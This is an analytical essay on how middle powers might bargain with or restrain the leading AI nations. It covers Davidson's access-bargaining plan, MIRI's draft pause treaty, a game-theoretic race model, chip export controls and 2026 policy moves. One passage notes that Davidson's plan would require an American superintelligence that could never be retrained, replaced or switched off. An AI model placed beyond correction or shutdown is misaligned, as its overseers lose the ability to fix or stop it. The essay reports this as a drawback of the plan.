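Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought proposes that middle powers bargain for access to AI instead of trying to stop it. They would help the United States compete with China and, in return, insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies. They could strengthen their position by hosting the AI companies' data centres and investing in the companies once they go public. They would also cultivate China as a second supplier of AI, so that they could credibly threaten to send it their chips and chipmaking tools if the United States cut them off.

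A second supplier limits what the first can demand, even if nobody ever uses it. If American AI is worth 100 to Britain and Chinese AI is worth 60, Britain would give up at most 40 for American access. With no Chinese option, it would give up up to 100.

Davidson also proposes a plan in case the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would demand that American superintelligence refuse to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. He admits that the promise would bind the United States only if it could never retrain, replace or switch off the AI, so Americans would have to give the AI a great deal of power. He also warns that middle powers lose leverage with every year they wait.

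Bargaining for access avoids free-riding, because the United States can sell AI to Japan and refuse it to France. This also makes the countries easier to divide, since each can offer Washington a better deal than its neighbour did. Bargaining does little to restrain the leader and may speed it up. Davidson counts it as an advantage of his plan that stronger middle powers could press for a pause, but the plan has them helping one side of the race in the meantime.

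### Reducing the coalition to two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which are the first two members of its executive council. The council is deliberately small so that few governments have to agree before the rules can change.

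Starting with two makes the collective-action problem simpler. Each government knows that the agreement fails without it, so neither can leave the job to the other. What remains is the fear of pausing while the other secretly continues, and most of the draft deals with that:

- It bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
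- It allows nobody to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed, 16 such chips would need roughly two years to reach the ban's limit.
- It restricts research into better training methods. The computing power needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, so a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would slip under the limit in about two years.

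The United States and China could start the agreement by themselves, but it would not work without other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in everyone else, first with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, then with export controls and sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states could as a last resort carry out narrow cyber or military operations against a site where somebody was building superintelligence. MIRI argues elsewhere that the agreement does not need every country, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing.

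MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. These alliances show that rivals can cooperate despite deep distrust. But Athens had no hope of gaining Persia's power for itself, whereas the United States and China might each hope to build superintelligence safely and win. MIRI acknowledges that the threat from superintelligence may not look clear or external, but expects it to become clearer with time.

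Whether two rivals would choose to pause depends on what each thinks it could win and lose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice with four variables:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning how far one country leads the other.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. A *C* of 1 means that this would be as bad as a safe victory would be good.
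- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Each country either races or pauses, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. If both make the same choice, a leader ahead by Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a loss of control −*C* to both. Racing while the other side pauses improves a country's odds of winning, from 50% to 82% when the two are level, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. A country can then expect 0.5 from a joint pause and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) from breaking it, so keeping the pause is better when *C* is above 1.6.

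The general rule is that a country keeps a mutual pause if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e<sup>−(1−*s*)/σ</sup>) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1

where *s* is the 85% chance that racing ends safely. A similar formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a country pauses even though its rival is racing. Together they divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The table applies the formulas with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, and gives the values of *C* for each outcome.

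| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 60% | below 2.1 | never | 2.1 to 6.9 | above 6.9 |
| 80% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.1 | never | above 3.1 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | never | above 3.7 |

When two countries are level, a pause is possible at a fairly low *C* but depends on trust over a wide range. When one is far ahead, trust matters less, but the country behind may keep racing after the leader has stopped. Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier. With the two countries level and *W* at 0.7, a mutual pause can hold once *C* passes 0.8, half the earlier value. Assurances that the winner will not dominate the loser, like those Patell and Guest discuss, would therefore help.

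Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's interest if governments are afraid enough of losing control, and that this fear is growing. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of government safety institutes. These show concern, but a government sacrifices far less by founding an institute than by giving up a lead.

The model also makes a pause look more attractive than it would be in real life, because it assumes that when both countries pause, one of them still wins in the end, safely and with the same odds as before. This describes a careful race, and a country that expected an indefinite ban would have less reason to agree. The result also depends on the 15% risk. If governments put the risk at 5%, two equal rivals need a *C* of at least 2.9, not 1.6, to keep a mutual pause.

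Roussel and colleagues leave other countries out of their model, but expect from earlier work that more competitors would make a pause harder. A middle power with no chance of winning would not be a competitor. It could suffer catastrophe or subordination but could not win the prize, so in the model it always wants both superpowers to pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a later plan that also depends on a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries approaching superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

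### Chip controls as a working coalition

Since 2023, a coalition of chip suppliers organised by the United States, the leading AI power, has been restraining China's development of AI.

| Government | Main controls on exports to China |
|---|---|
| United States | Licences for advanced AI chips and the tools to make them from October 2022, tightened in 2023 and extended to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 |
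| Netherlands | No EUV machines since 2019; licences for advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation, from September 2023, with two older models added a year later |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023 |

The United States was the first to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, and it acted alone, so its toolmakers lost orders that Dutch and Japanese competitors could fill. Washington pressed both governments until they agreed in January 2023 to join the restrictions. It can also penalise them through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. When Washington widened the rule in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had adopted controls of their own.

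The months between the agreement and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. ASML's sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. Sales to China would fall much less than that share, from about €9.5 billion to about €8.9 billion, because ASML's sales elsewhere are growing. The 2026 estimate is a fifth of the €44 billion to €45 billion in total sales that ASML forecasts, according to Bakolia (2026), in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*.

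Senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to tighten the rules. It would give allies 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to adopt controls comparable to America's. If negotiations failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. The restrictions would also cover repairs and software updates for machines in named Chinese factories.

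The coalition's greatest unused leverage is servicing chipmaking machines. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without ASML's maintenance their factories would produce more and more defective chips within 12 to 18 months.

Servicing is also where the Dutch have most to lose. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating income by slightly more. On this year's forecast, the lost revenue would be more than €6 billion, or almost three quarters of ASML's sales to China. The United States, which wants the embargo most, would leave much of the burden to a small ally. Olson and Zeckhauser found the opposite pattern in NATO, where the ally with the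 largest stake carried the heaviest burden.

Washington could offer to share the loss, as Britain once subsidised armies on the continent. The sum is about 1% of what five American technology companies may spend on capital projects this year. But the bill relies on a penalty, and a payment would address only some of the Dutch objections. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. The Dutch government also fears Chinese retaliation and wants to decide each licence itself. IO+ adds the complaint that the bill is unfair because American companies such as Nvidia still sell some advanced AI chips to China.

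ASML's managers argue that further controls would speed up China's efforts to build rival machines. They have an interest in saying so, and the existing ban on EUV exports has already given China a strong reason to try. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The argument is somewhat persuasive for controls on servicing, because a factory that can no longer maintain its Dutch machines will pay much more for a mediocre Chinese one than it would now.

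The controls leak in several ways. Smugglers have moved Nvidia chips into China through third countries. In 2024 analysts found a part made by the Taiwanese company TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the part for another Chinese customer. Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which the Commerce Department recently barred with some exemptions. Bakolia reports that American officials worried in June that an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied.

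By late November 2026 the coalition was intact, but its members disagreed over the bill, which its sponsors expected to attach to the annual defence spending law. On November 25 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government wanted to stop the bill from passing. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it, and that his government and the European Union might respond together, possibly with countermeasures. A joint response would be the kind of mutual protection needed in the example of the ten countries, but it would protect a member from the coalition's own leader.

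Like COCOM, which denied technology to the Soviet bloc, this coalition has lasted because its leader, the United States, is strong enough to push reluctant members along. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that the same suppliers could restrain the United States, since nobody would be pushing them. Their machines and materials would give them the means, but the last four years show that even a partial embargo takes years of argument among close allies.

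### What middle powers have done since spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, and the European Union received an offer of access after talks. Most other governments got no access. Chatham House sees two options for them, aligning with a superpower or coordinating with each other, and prefers the second. It suggests building on an existing network that shares information about AI risks, though governments did not design it for political action.

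The case for coordinating grew stronger in June, when countries that had bargained for access to AI models learned how quickly they could lose it. An American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until the government lifted the controls.

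Most governments moved closer to Washington. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power for AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The European Union joined in late June after France dropped its opposition. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both. But Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers that did not involve China. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

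Some middle powers are also building their own AI capacity. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing AI for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interrupt the project. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. Brookings compares this funding with more than $700 billion in capital spending by five American companies in 2026. These projects give their owners more choice of supplier, but they do not slow the leader.

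Few middle powers have used their laws to restrain AI developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on four subjects: assessing serious risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules on at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on their findings.

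Schwab and colleagues treat Leicht's scepticism as an open question, and their results partly support him. Governments mostly regulate the companies that use AI, which they can reach, rather than the foreign companies that build it. But Schwab and colleagues argue that a country can close many of the resulting gaps without waiting for an international agreement. A binding evaluation requirement would be a modest step compared with an embargo, but the first country to enforce such a requirement might still lose access to the best models.

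Brookings wants middle powers to pool money, data and government purchasing. To prevent free-riding, members would get access to shared computing power and models only as long as they contributed. Major spending would need a large majority, so no single member could block it. This may well hold a group together, because only those who contribute benefit. Restraining a leader offers no such exclusive benefit, and Brookings advises against using Europe's and Asia's hold on lithography, memory and materials to apply pressure at all.
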